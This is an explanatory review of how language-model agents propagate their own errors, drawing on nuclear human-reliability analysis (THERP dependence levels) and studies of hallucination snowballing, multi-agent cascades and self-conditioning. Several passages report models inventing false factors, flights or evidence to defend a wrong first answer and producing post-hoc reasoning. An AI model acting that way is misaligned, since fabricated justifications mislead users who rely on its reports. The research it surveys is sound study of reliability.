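# Error propagation when language-model agents condition on their own earlier outputs

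## How an agent reuses its own output, and how dependence between human errors is measured

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in steps, often with tools such as a web browser, a file reader or a code interpreter. At each step the model reads what it wrote at earlier steps, including any mistakes, so an error can cause later errors in the same run or make them more likely. This is called error propagation.

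Suppose a company asks an agent whether an order fits a budget of $6,000. The agent opens a scanned invoice for 1,200 parts, misreads the unit price of $3.40 as $8.40, and writes the wrong price in its working notes. Two steps later it multiplies 8.40 by 1,200 and gets $10,080, when the true total is $4,080. It then reports that the order is over budget and drafts an email asking the supplier for a discount. The agent multiplied and compared correctly, but every later step that needed the price gave a wrong result because of the one misread digit. The agent could have reopened the invoice at any point, as agents sometimes do.

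### How a model's own text becomes its input

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This is next-token generation. For an output of three tokens the probability is

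P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

where the bar means "given", and where every term also depends on whatever text came before the output. Each token therefore depends on all the tokens before it, by construction.

A language model's context is the text it reads before producing its next output. An agent runs the model in a loop. The model reads the context and writes either text or a request to use a tool. The surrounding program carries out any request and adds the result to the context, and the model then reads the longer context and writes again. Each cycle is a step, and the full record of a run is a trajectory. The model's parameters normally stay fixed during a run, so anything the agent carries from one step to the next must be stored in the context or in a file that the agent later reads back into the context.

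The model receives its context as a single sequence, so the user's instructions, the scanned invoice, the tool results and the model's own notes all pass through the same computation. Special markers show where one speaker's turn ends and another's begins, and training can teach a model to give some turns more authority than others. But the markers are tokens like the rest, and nothing attached to the figure "8.40" records that it came from a blurry scan, or that the model gave "3" a probability of, say, 40% when the software picked "8". If the invoice is still in the context, the model may be able to reread it and recognize the uncertainty again. On long tasks the invoice is often gone, because many agent programs shorten the context by replacing old steps with a summary. The summary can keep the wrong price without the invoice that would have corrected it.

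In the first and largest phase of training, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, the training procedure supplies the real token, whatever the model guessed, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. When the model runs, it continues from its own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Finished human writing also contains few examples of mid-course correction, because authors remove most of their errors before publishing and then use the figures they have stated consistently.

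This account fits older models better than current ones. Developers now train reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, largely by reinforcement learning. The model generates complete attempts, and the training procedure rewards the ones that succeed. The model is therefore trained on its own text, including text with errors, and is rewarded when it recovers from them. The mismatch is still a reason to expect error propagation, though less of it in newer models, but this reasoning doesn't establish how much occurs.

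Researchers can measure how an early error affects a model's later output because the model treats its own text as ordinary input. They write the opening of the model's turn themselves, with a mistake in it, and let the model continue. This technique is called prefilling, and the inserted mistake is called a planted error. The model has no record of whether it wrote the passage, beyond what the text itself shows. Researchers can run the same task hundreds of times with the planted error and hundreds of times without it, then compare the results.

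Results from planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, because a planted error may be a mistake the model would almost never make. The model may then spot it more easily or continue from it clumsily. Natural errors, however, cluster in hard tasks, so an agent that has already made one is more likely to be in a run where it would have made further errors anyway.

### Why safety engineers do not multiply error probabilities

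Nuclear safety engineers faced the same problem with human errors decades earlier. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates how likely people are to make errors in safety-critical work. *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces the field to Alan Swain, who presented an early version of his Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) at a 1962 symposium. Swain and his colleagues at Sandia Laboratories first collected data mainly for the assembly of US nuclear weapons, and later extended the method to power plants. The final handbook appeared in 1983. An analyst using THERP breaks a job into small actions, gives each an error probability, and combines them along the branches of a tree. For skilled actions, this probability is usually between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

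Dependence matters when an analyst combines error probabilities. If two actions are independent, the chance that a person fails at both is the product of the two error probabilities. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft of the 1983 handbook, described a technician who sets up test equipment and then calibrates three instruments with it. They put the chance of a faulty setup at 0.01. If the setup is faulty, the first instrument will look wrong, and the technician will adjust it. When the second also looks wrong, they judged that nine times in ten he would grow suspicious and recheck his equipment. If he did not, he would adjust the third as well. The chance of miscalibrating all three is then 0.01 × 1.0 × 0.1 × 1.0, or 1 in 1,000. If the analyst had treated the three miscalibrations as independent,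 each with a probability of 0.01, the answer would have been 1 in a million.

The technician resembles the agent with the invoice because he adjusts each instrument competently but to a wrong reference. He also has a chance to notice the mistake, since each additional instrument that seems to need adjusting is more evidence that the setup is wrong.

Swain and Guttmann distinguished two kinds of dependence between errors. In direct dependence, the first failure changes the odds of the second, for example by making the next task harder. In common-cause dependence, one influence such as stress raises the odds of both. They did not find the distinction very useful for people, since nearly everything that links one person's actions passes through that person's state of mind. In *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, Boring (2015) proposed a simulation model with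 no direct dependence. Shared conditions such as stress carry over from one subtask to the next, but the first failure does not itself raise the chance of the second.

If an agent misreads an invoice and then a delivery note, the first error may have caused the second, or both scans may be bad. These cases are hard to tell apart from trajectories alone. Planting an error in the agent's earlier output separates them, because it changes the earlier text but not the scans.

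### The five levels of dependence

Swain and Guttmann thought the best way to handle dependence was to count how often people fail the second action after failing the first. They rarely had such counts, so they built a model. For each action, it uses a base error probability k, the chance of failing the action when earlier actions have no influence on it. The analyst then judges which of five levels of dependence links the action to the one before, and an equation gives the conditional error probability, the chance of failing the action given that the previous action failed.

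| Level of dependence | Chance of failure after a failure | Result for k = 0.01 | Result for k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.505 | 0.625 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under high dependence, a first failure raises the probability of a second from k = 0.01 to about one half. Swain and Guttmann worked through an example of three actions with base error probabilities of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.005, with low dependence between the first two and high dependence between the last two. The probability of failing all three was about 2.7 in 100,000. Multiplying the base probabilities gives 1.5 in 100 million, a figure nearly 1,800 times lower that they called unbelievable for most human activities.

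The equations look like five separate rules, but Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, showed that they are one rule with one adjustable number. The low-dependence equation is the same as 1/20 + (19/20)k, a weighted average of certainty and k. The other levels only change the weights. With a for the degree of dependence, written as a fraction,

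P(fail | previous failure) = a + (1 − a)k

and the five levels are a = 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. Solving for a gives the inverse:

a = (P − k)/(1 − k)

Here P is the probability that the second action fails given that the first has failed. The degree of dependence is the increase from k to P, divided by the increase from k to 1. An experimenter who knows k only has to estimate P, which takes two counts: the number of trials in which the first action failed, and the number of those in which the second also failed.

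The simpler measure, how many times likelier a failure becomes, is misleading when base rates differ. Low dependence makes failure about six times as likely at k = 0.01 but only 1.15 times as likely at k = 0.25. Agents attempt tasks of very different difficulty, so differences in this ratio across studies would mostly reflect how hard the tasks were. Using a instead removes the effect of k, to the extent that the equation's linear form holds.

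Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent gets a step wrong in 10 of 100 runs when its context is clean and in 46 of 100 when the context contains a planted error. Then k = 0.10, P = 0.46 and a = 0.36/0.90 = 0.40, slightly below high dependence. In people, k is hard to measure. Yang and Park assumed that earlier actions had already influenced every action in their simulator data, so they had no clean measurement of k and borrowed a standard value of 0.001 from another method. With an agent, the experimenter can measure k by deleting the error and running the step again.

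### Where the values came from

The numbers 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2 look more precise than they are. Yang and Park state that the values had no documented technical basis, that the handbook recommended revising them as data came in, and that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The 1980 draft does record some of the reasoning. Swain and Guttmann aimed at about 5%, 15% and 50% of the distance between k and certainty. They had tried placing the three middle levels at roughly 25%, 50% and 75%, but dropped that scheme because the jump from zero to low dependence was far too large. They also rejected a logarithmic scale because it made double failures look implausibly rare. They judged the equations by whether they led to "believable answers" for work in power plants, and they labelled the values interim. Boring quotes Swain as saying decades later that the data tables in THERP were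 "not written in stone" and that he was disappointed at how little research had followed. Yang and Park have now begun to estimate a from simulator experiments.

The scale is a sound unit of measurement, but its five marks come from expert judgement. A score of a = 0.5 for agents would be a definite result about them, but describing it as "high dependence, as in people" would compare a measured value with one that experts set by convention.

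Choosing a level for a given pair of actions is also a matter of judgement. Swain and Guttmann's guidelines put dependence higher when two actions are close together in time and space and when they serve the same function. They illustrate this with a person checking their own tax return. If the person adds up a column of figures and immediately adds it again in the same direction, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding in the opposite direction the second time lowers the dependence, though not to zero, because a badly written 3 that looked like an 8 the first time probably will again. After a day's wait, the second addition is practically independent of the first. But the person is still likely to misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, so Swain and Guttmann would assume high or complete dependence for that error.

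Under these guidelines, an agent's steps could be rated at almost any level of dependence. They follow each other within seconds, serve one task and come from one model, which suggests high dependence. Yet Swain and Guttmann usually assumed zero dependence between the steps of a written procedure that an operator is following, and many agents work from something like a written plan. Dependence also varies with the steps being compared. In the invoice example, multiplying the price by the quantity is completely dependent on the misreading, while looking up the supplier's email address is independent of it.

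Later work also differs on how often to expect dependence. Boring summarises the common assumption as "error begets error": a crew that does not realise it has made an error keeps acting on false assumptions until something changes its mindset. *Assessing dependency in SPAR-H*, a paper on a simplified descendant of THERP, starts from the premise that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have the analyst identify how the first failure changes the circumstances of the second action, for instance by leaving less time or by carrying over a wrong understanding of the situation. The analyst then recalculates the error probability under the changed circumstances, instead of choosing a level of dependence by how much the two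 actions have in common. This comes close to describing the effect of an agent's error, which changes the text from which the next step begins.

Two simplifications in THERP fit agents badly. The model assumes that only the immediately preceding action influences the next one, which Swain and Guttmann admitted was not entirely valid even for people. An agent's context may show an error from forty steps back as clearly as one from the last step. THERP also leaves out negative dependence, where a failure makes the next failure less likely because the person takes more care. Swain and Guttmann thought this was relatively rare in power plants, and Yang and Park set any negative estimate of *a* to zero. An agent that receives an error message after a bad command might well do better on its next attempt, and setting negative estimates to zero would hide that improvement.

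More dependence between actions can raise or lower the chance of failure. Swain and Guttmann's calculation uses three actions with base error probabilities of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. Moving from low to high dependence raises the chance of failing all three from about 6 in a million to about 3 in 10,000. It lowers the chance of failing at least one from 0.06 to 0.036, because dependence also makes a success more likely after a success. Dependence concentrates errors in fewer runs, which is harmful when later actions are meant to catch earlier errors, as with a check or a backup valve, but can help when every action must go right. Agents do both kinds of work, so multiplying the success rates of their steps can overestimate or underestimate their reliability.

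Agents can then be compared with operators by measuring a, which lies between 0 and 1. It shows how far the chance of an error at a later step moves from k towards certainty when the agent has already made an error at an earlier step.

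## Defending a wrong first answer: hallucination snowballing

The agent with the invoice did correct arithmetic on a wrong price. A model can also state new falsehoods that fit an earlier mistake, including some that it rejects in a separate conversation. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) called this hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In 2024 they published a longer version of the paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, with a third model and harder questions.

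### Three sets of questions

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. All the questions in a set have the same correct answer, so a model that answers wrongly can support its answer only with one kind of false claim.

The prime-number questions ask whether a number such as 9677 is prime. All 500 numbers are prime, so a model that answers "no" has to invent a factorisation to support its answer. The senator questions ask whether any US senator ever represented a given state and attended a given college. The dataset excludes every pair that matches a real senator, so a model that answers "yes" has to name someone who doesn't fit. The flight questions list 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and ask whether a route leads from one city to another. The flights form two unconnected networks, with the start in one and the destination in the other, so a model that answers "yes"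 has to invent a flight.

Each question takes several steps to answer properly. Proving that 9677 is prime by trial division requires dividing it by each of the 25 primes up to 97. A flight question requires tracing every route from the starting city, and a senator question requires recalling a state's senators and checking where each one studied.

The models rarely worked through the problem before answering, and most of their answers were wrong. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5's was 98.4% of the time. LLaMA-2-70B-chat often committed to an answer within the first few tokens.

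| Model | Wrong on primes | Wrong on senators | Wrong on flights | Wrong on average | False claims recognised in a separate session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.8% | 30.6% | 82.0% | 60.1% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 74.8% | 87.0% | 88.4% | 83.4% | 87% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-chat | 49.6% | 53.0% | 97.4% | 66.7% | 94% |

GPT-4 did worse than chance, perhaps partly because it favors one answer. A model that says "no" to every large number would get all 500 primes wrong, and the set has no composite numbers to reveal this bias.

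The last column of the table gives the results of a second test. After each wrong answer, the team extracted the false claim from the model's explanation, opened a new session, and asked the same model about that claim alone. GPT-3.5 rejected 67% of its own false claims, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA-2 94%. Each figure is an average of three rates, which sometimes differ widely. GPT-3.5, for example, rejected 97% of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factors.

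In one question, GPT-4 was given a list of flights and asked whether a traveller could get from city F to city I. The list had flights from F to H, H to K, G to B and B to I, but none leaving K. GPT-4 answered yes and gave the route F, H, K, G, B, I, which includes a nonexistent flight from K to G. In a new session with the same list, it correctly answered that there was no flight from K to G. GPT-4 made a similar error when it factored the prime 9791 as 13 × 751, which equals 9763. Asked separately, it denied that 9791 was divisible by either number.

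### Two proposed causes

Zhang and colleagues proposed that snowballing requires both early commitment to an answer and a question that the model can't solve in a single step of generation. People usually answer a yes/no question before explaining, and the models had learned to do the same. If the question takes more than one step, the model must choose "yes" or "no" before it has done the work, and will sometimes choose wrongly. The wrong answer stays in the context, and a coherent explanation has to agree with it.

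"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" bases its claim about what a model can't compute in a single step on a theoretical result by William Merrill, one of its authors, and Ashish Sabharwal. Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer (the type of neural network behind these models) cannot test primality or trace connections through a graph while generating one token. The result holds only for inputs above some size, so it doesn't prove that twelve flights are too many to trace in one step. It also doesn't cover the senator questions, which are hard because they require recalling and combining facts.

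The account is plausible, but the main experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first word. That would require planting the first word, as researchers later planted errors in longer work. Zhang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect when they changed how the models produced their answers.

### Temperature, beam search and step-by-step prompting

In the main experiment, the software always picked the most likely next token. Raising the temperature makes less likely tokens more common, which might sometimes let a model avoid a bad first word, but it made almost no difference. GPT-4's average error rate fell from 83.4% to 81.7% at the highest temperature the team tried, and GPT-3.5's fell from 60.1% to 58.5%.

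Beam search keeps several candidate texts at once and selects the one with the highest overall probability. In principle, a text that began with the right answer could end up more probable than one that began with the wrong answer and then needed an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's models didn't offer beam search, so the team tested it only on LLaMA-2, with ten candidates. Errors on primes fell from 49.6% to 35.2%, errors on senators rose from 53.0% to 73.0%, and the average error rate stayed at 66.7%.

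Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question had a much larger effect on the GPT models. GPT-4's average error rate fell to 3.9% and GPT-3.5's to 9.4%, and both answered every senator question correctly. LLaMA-2's error rate stayed at 66.9%. This supports the view that answering too early caused most of the GPT models' errors, although the prompt also let them work through the calculation, which would help even if answering early did no harm.

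Some errors remained, and they could snowball within the reasoning. In one flight question, GPT-3.5 wrote that city E had three outgoing flights when it had two, and its next step relied on the nonexistent flight.

The prompt also helped less on harder questions. The researchers combined three questions into one, for example by asking whether any of three numbers was not prime. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 got 56.9% of these wrong and GPT-3.5 got 60.2% wrong. The researchers read the outputs and found that the models were again committing to answers too early.

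### What the recognition test measures

Zhang and colleagues define the "snowball rate" as the share of a model's incorrect claims that it can recognise as incorrect. The rates of 67%, 87% and 94% are therefore based only on claims already known to be false, so they don't measure how often models make errors or the chance that one error leads to another.

Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 answered 1,251 of the 1,500 questions wrongly and recognised the false claim in 1,086 of those cases. With it, GPT-4 answered 58 wrongly and recognised the false claim in 55. The snowball rate rose from 87% to 95%, while the number of snowballed answers fell by about 95%.

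Measuring the degree of dependence requires both the conditional error probability P and the base error probability k. In these question sets P is close to 1 by design. A prime has no true factorisation, so a model that has called one composite can avoid a false claim only by withdrawing its answer, which GPT-4 did in a few cases. Measuring k would require the rate at which the model accepts false factors when it hasn't already given a wrong answer. The recognition test doesn't measure this rate, because it covers only the false claims that each model happened to make. It also includes no true claims, so a model that answered "no" to every question about divisibility would recognise all of its false factors without understanding division.

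The test shows that missing knowledge can't explain most of these false claims. Checking whether 13 divides 9791 takes one division, and GPT-4 usually got such checks right. The first answer was hard to get right in one step, but the model made avoidable errors in its explanation.

### Models that reason before answering

All three models are old, and OpenAI changed the systems behind its model names during the study. When the team repeated the main experiment in March 2024, GPT-3.5's average error rate had risen to 88.6% and GPT-4's had fallen to 75.9%, though GPT-4 was wrong on 98.8% of the primes.

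Reasoning models don't normally answer in the first word. No one seems to have published a rerun of the three question sets on such models, and the original sets would probably be too easy for them, since GPT-4 made few errors with a one-line prompt. More recent work studies errors that arise inside the reasoning.

*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) comes closest to the recognition test. It defines a "context-sensitive" hallucination as a false statement that a model makes partway through its reasoning, although it gives the correct fact when given that step alone. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) similarly separates errors that a model makes however the question is put from errors on facts that it can state correctly elsewhere, and places snowballing in the second group. The review *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025)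 concluded that reasoning models do better on complex tasks but can hallucinate more than other models on simple factual questions.

The most direct recent evidence on defending a wrong belief comes from *TuringSpace* (2026), which had models solve interactive visual puzzles. Its analysis covers openly available models with long, fully visible reasoning. A wrong belief usually formed in the first steps, and more than four fifths of the reasoning then built on it. The models switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts. In nearly all of those, the model noticed its error only when the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved, for instance after a wrong move had ended the game. The models also invented evidence for their wrong belief, even though they could check the screenshot, and did so especially when they had reasoned out a correct alternative or thought for longer.

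This looks like snowballing in models that reason before answering. But another model, Claude Opus 5.5, labelled the attempts. Errors on visual puzzles may also be unusually hard to correct, because the model has to reread an image it has already misread. The result doesn't carry over directly to text, where a model can often recheck a claim by calculation.

Writing the reasoning first also doesn't guarantee that the reasoning decides the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered small models towards a different answer by altering their internal activity. In one puzzle, the golfer Mya finished below Ada, and Mel finished above Ada. The model had originally judged "Ada finished first" to be implausible. After steering, it restated the clue about Mel backwards, with Ada above Mel, and validly concluded from this false clue that Ada came first. Because the experimenters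 changed the answer independently of the question, this is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the original study. However, the model in this example has only about 1.5 billion parameters, and strong steering can break a model. One heavily steered response was close to gibberish.

An error can also come from the user. In *MM-Snowball* (2026), a simulated user describes something that isn't in an image and then asks questions that build on it. Models tended to stay consistent with the false conversation and neglect the image. Since the user introduced the error, some of this is deference to a person rather than defence of the model's own mistake.

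### When an error passes to another agent

In many commercial systems, several agents divide a task and each works from another's text. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a chain of four agents that analyse company finances, all running on GPT-4o mini. A Researcher takes figures from official filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the previous agent's text, so none of them sees the filings.

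The team inserted 346 false figures into the Researcher's output across 140 questions. They shifted dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 points. After each stage, they asked GPT-4o, which had not helped write the report, to flag suspicious claims without seeing the correct figures. They also ran a simple program that compared the numbers with reference data.

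| Text checked | GPT-4o | Comparison program | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's report | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection of inserted errors fell most between the Researcher and the Analyst, when figures became calculations, which are harder to check. In the paper's invented example, a false cost of $71.2 billion becomes "an 8.3% increase", and a reader has to undo the calculation to check it. Once the Writer adds a reason, such as supply-chain trouble, the explanation makes the figure look more plausible. Singh and Pawar write that every inserted error was detectable at the first stage, but they report a detection rate of 97.7% there. Their tables support only the weaker claim that each error was caught at some stage.

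The decline in detection probably overstates how much harder the errors became to detect, because a checker can't flag a figure that the Writer left out. In a second version of the chain, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 96.8% of the false figures were recognisable in the Researcher's text but only 65.9% in the Writer's. Some of the missing figures had changed into other numbers, and others may have disappeared.

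Stronger models caught more errors at the start of the chain. Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0% of those in the Researcher's figures, but Singh and Pawar only projected its detection rate at the end, at 60% to 65%. A false but plausible amount is hard for any model to spot without the source. When Singh and Pawar put an automatic check after every agent in the Gemini chain, 16.2% of the false figures survived, against 58.4% with one check at the end. The end check could flag errors but not correct them, so the design of the comparison favours early checks.

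Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors became rarer along a chain of models. In 500 runs on ten general topics, such as DNA and the Roman Empire, two or three models answered in turn, and each later model read the original question and all earlier answers. Across three models, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The team also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next and counted 35.2% as corrected and 7.3% as amplified.

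Part of the improvement came from agents deleting 11.4% of claims, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. The order of the models also matters. The reported averages imply that in the main runs GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3, which had the lowest score (lower is better), always went last. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 to 0.338, and the two worst orders ended with GPT-5.3. Even then, GPT-5.3 did better than the 0.418 it scored when answering alone, so reading other models' answers seems to have helped.

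The two studies differ most in what each agent could read. Singh and Pawar's later agents didn't have the filings and weren't told to doubt the figures, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues' agents had the original question, all earlier answers and often different training. A different model is less likely to share the first one's mistakes. In Jamshidi and colleagues' study, a single model revising its own answer reached only 0.371, though its factual accuracy was slightly higher than the chain's, at 0.781. That comparison changes both the reader and the model, so we can't tell which one matters.

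An agent rereading its own work can check a figure against the source, unless a summary has replaced the source. The Writer in Singh and Pawar's chain could not. Singh and Pawar didn't test a single agent doing all four jobs with the filings in view, so their results can't separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of losing the source.

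## Building on a wrong intermediate result

A wrong result that stays in the context can harm later steps in two ways. Suppose an agent is adding up expenses and writes 40 + 25 = 75 instead of 65. The next receipt is for 10, so it writes 85. The addition is correct, but this total and every later one are 10 too high because they inherit the first error. Now suppose the same agent also has to price 12 train tickets at 7 each, which has nothing to do with the running total, and writes 94 instead of 84. Any model may make such a mistake occasionally, but if the agent makes them more often when its context contains an earlier mistake, the earlier mistake has made it worse at a step that doesn't depend on it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) called this effect self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

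Replacing 75 with 65 and redoing the additions removes the inherited errors but leaves the ticket price wrong. An inherited error is not evidence that the model has become less reliable, because a careful bookkeeper who trusted the 75 would also have written 85. To separate inherited errors from self-conditioning, a researcher has to score each step against the input the model actually used, so that writing 85 after 75 counts as correct.

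### A running sum with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that makes this scoring easy. The model receives a dictionary that assigns whole numbers between −99 and 99 to 100 five-letter words, such as 88 for "alarm" and −31 for "coach". At each turn it receives one or more of the words and reports the running total of all values so far. After "alarm, coach" the total is 57. After "doubt, cable", worth −64 and −32, it is −39. The model is given both the knowledge and the plan, so it only has to look up numbers and add them. If it wrote 67 on the first turn and −29 on the second, the first would count as an error and the second as correct, because 67 − 64 − 32 = −29.

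The team first tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn. Larger models went more turns before their first error, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the runs went on. Inherited errors can't explain this drop, because the scoring excludes them.

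The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when the team asked only for a lookup or only for the sum of two numbers, so the arithmetic itself was not the problem. When the models received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, accuracy declined slowly. It fell fastest when they had to both look up each number and keep the total.

A longer run gives a model both a longer context and more of its own mistakes to read. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, planting errors at a chosen rate. With a fully correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Three much larger models without a reasoning mode, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect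 at turn 100 after a correct history but also lost accuracy as the planted error rate rose.

Sinha and colleagues compare this to how a model learns from worked examples in its prompt. The running-sum prompt contains such examples, and a model that continues their pattern may also continue a pattern of wrong totals. But the three largest models made almost no errors after a correct history, so they would rarely start such a pattern themselves.

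Sinha and colleagues found that reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3, the only family of reasoning models they tested this way. With reasoning switched on, the models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. The team suggests that reinforcement learning may shift a model away from continuing a pattern and toward getting the answer right. They also suggest that the model starts each turn fresh because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns.

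They also noticed that the models' reasoning never referred back to the earlier totals. If the models recalculated each total from the list of words, they avoided the wrong input. The models could do this because the dictionary and all the words were still in the context, but an agent whose source has been replaced by a summary could not.

Gemma3 models asked to think step by step still lost accuracy when the history contained errors, even when the planted reasoning matched the planted answers. Telling the models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma3 until the extra text filled the context. It barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while rechecking. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns worked better, but this method suits a running sum because the last total contains everything the next step needs.

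Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The team measured how many words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These four models all date from 2025, and the team did not plant errors in their histories. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six words.

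To see whether self-conditioning occurs in realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled it. They looked for notes that described an agent repeating an earlier mistake, but such notes could equally describe an inherited error. They also acknowledge that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is partly subjective.

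Experiments on self-conditioning are also limited because they have used planted histories with no environment (*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, 2026). A real agent's mistake may also have changed a file or placed an order, and correcting the transcript doesn't undo that.

### When it is safe to reuse an answer

Restarting from scratch would avoid both inherited errors and self-conditioning, but it would also discard correct work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied when a system can safely keep an intermediate answer (*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*).

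In the main experiment, models attempted 250 pairs of mathematics problems, one problem after the other. Four small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved the second problem 36.2% of the time when the prompt contained nothing from the first, 57.2% when it contained the first answer, and 58.3% when it also contained the reasoning.

The two problems in each pair are unrelated, so the 21-point gain can't come from reusing the first answer. The prompts also differed in their instructions, which may account for some or all of the gain. The experiment can't measure inherited errors because no step needs the earlier result.

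The study allows a weak test of self-conditioning. The team generated eight answers to each first problem and kept up to four, using one of two methods. One kept answers that matched the known solution. The other kept the most common answer if it had at least half the votes, and so could keep a wrong one. For each of eight reasoning models, success on the second problem differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between the methods. The four DeepSeek models averaged 57.9% with the vote and 57.2% with the known solutions.

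A wrong answer in one area of mathematics may do little harm in another. The two methods may also have kept nearly the same answers, because both kept some candidates even when none qualified. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how often each method kept a wrong answer.

A second experiment shows why an agent's repeated error may not have propagated from its earlier output. The models attempted each arithmetic problem 32 times, starting from scratch each time. The smallest DeepSeek model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on its first attempt, and 98% at least once in 32 attempts. It never solved a base-7 multiplication with seven or more digits. An agent that fails twice at such a multiplication may be unable to do it, whether or not it read its first failure.

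Liu and colleagues also worked out how accurate the checks on intermediate results have to be. Suppose a system checks each result, tries again if the check rejects it, and keeps the first result that passes. More retries make it likelier that something passes, but they don't make the accepted result likelier to be right. Let N be the number of steps, δ the acceptable chance of failing the whole task, and α the share of accepted results that are wrong. To guarantee success even if the system never repairs a wrong result that it has accepted, the system needs

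α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For 100 steps and a 95% chance of success, α has to be below about 0.0005, or one wrong result in every 2,000 accepted.

### A recurrence for rising error rates

Liu and colleagues also wrote down a simple model of self-conditioning. Let k again be the base error probability, and let qₜ be the chance of failing step t in an actual run. Each earlier error adds a fixed amount c to the chance of failure:

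qₜ ≈ k + c × (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₜ₋₁)

The sum in brackets is the expected number of earlier errors. Subtracting the same equation for step t − 1 leaves qₜ − qₜ₋₁ ≈ c × qₜ₋₁, so each step's error rate is (1 + c) times the one before. Starting from q₁ = k, this gives

qₜ ≈ k(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

If c is zero, the error rate stays at k. If k is 1% and c is 0.05, the error rate reaches 10.9% at step 50. By step 96 the formula gives more than 100%, but Liu and colleagues state that it holds only while the predicted probabilities stay below 100%. The THERP equation avoids this because it moves the probability only part of the way from k to 100%.

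Liu and colleagues present the recurrence as an intuition and did not fit k or c to data. The recurrence assumes that an error does the same harm one step later as fifty steps later, that no error ever leaves the context, and that all steps are equally hard. The last assumption makes c difficult to estimate from ordinary runs, because if later steps are harder, the error rate will rise even when c is zero. Sinha and colleagues' planted histories avoid this problem.

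### Anchors from the user and from the model

A wrong number can also pull a later answer toward it without entering the calculation, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A language model can reasonably give some weight to an answer a user suggests, because the user may know something the model doesn't. But rereading its own earlier answer gives the model no new information about the question.

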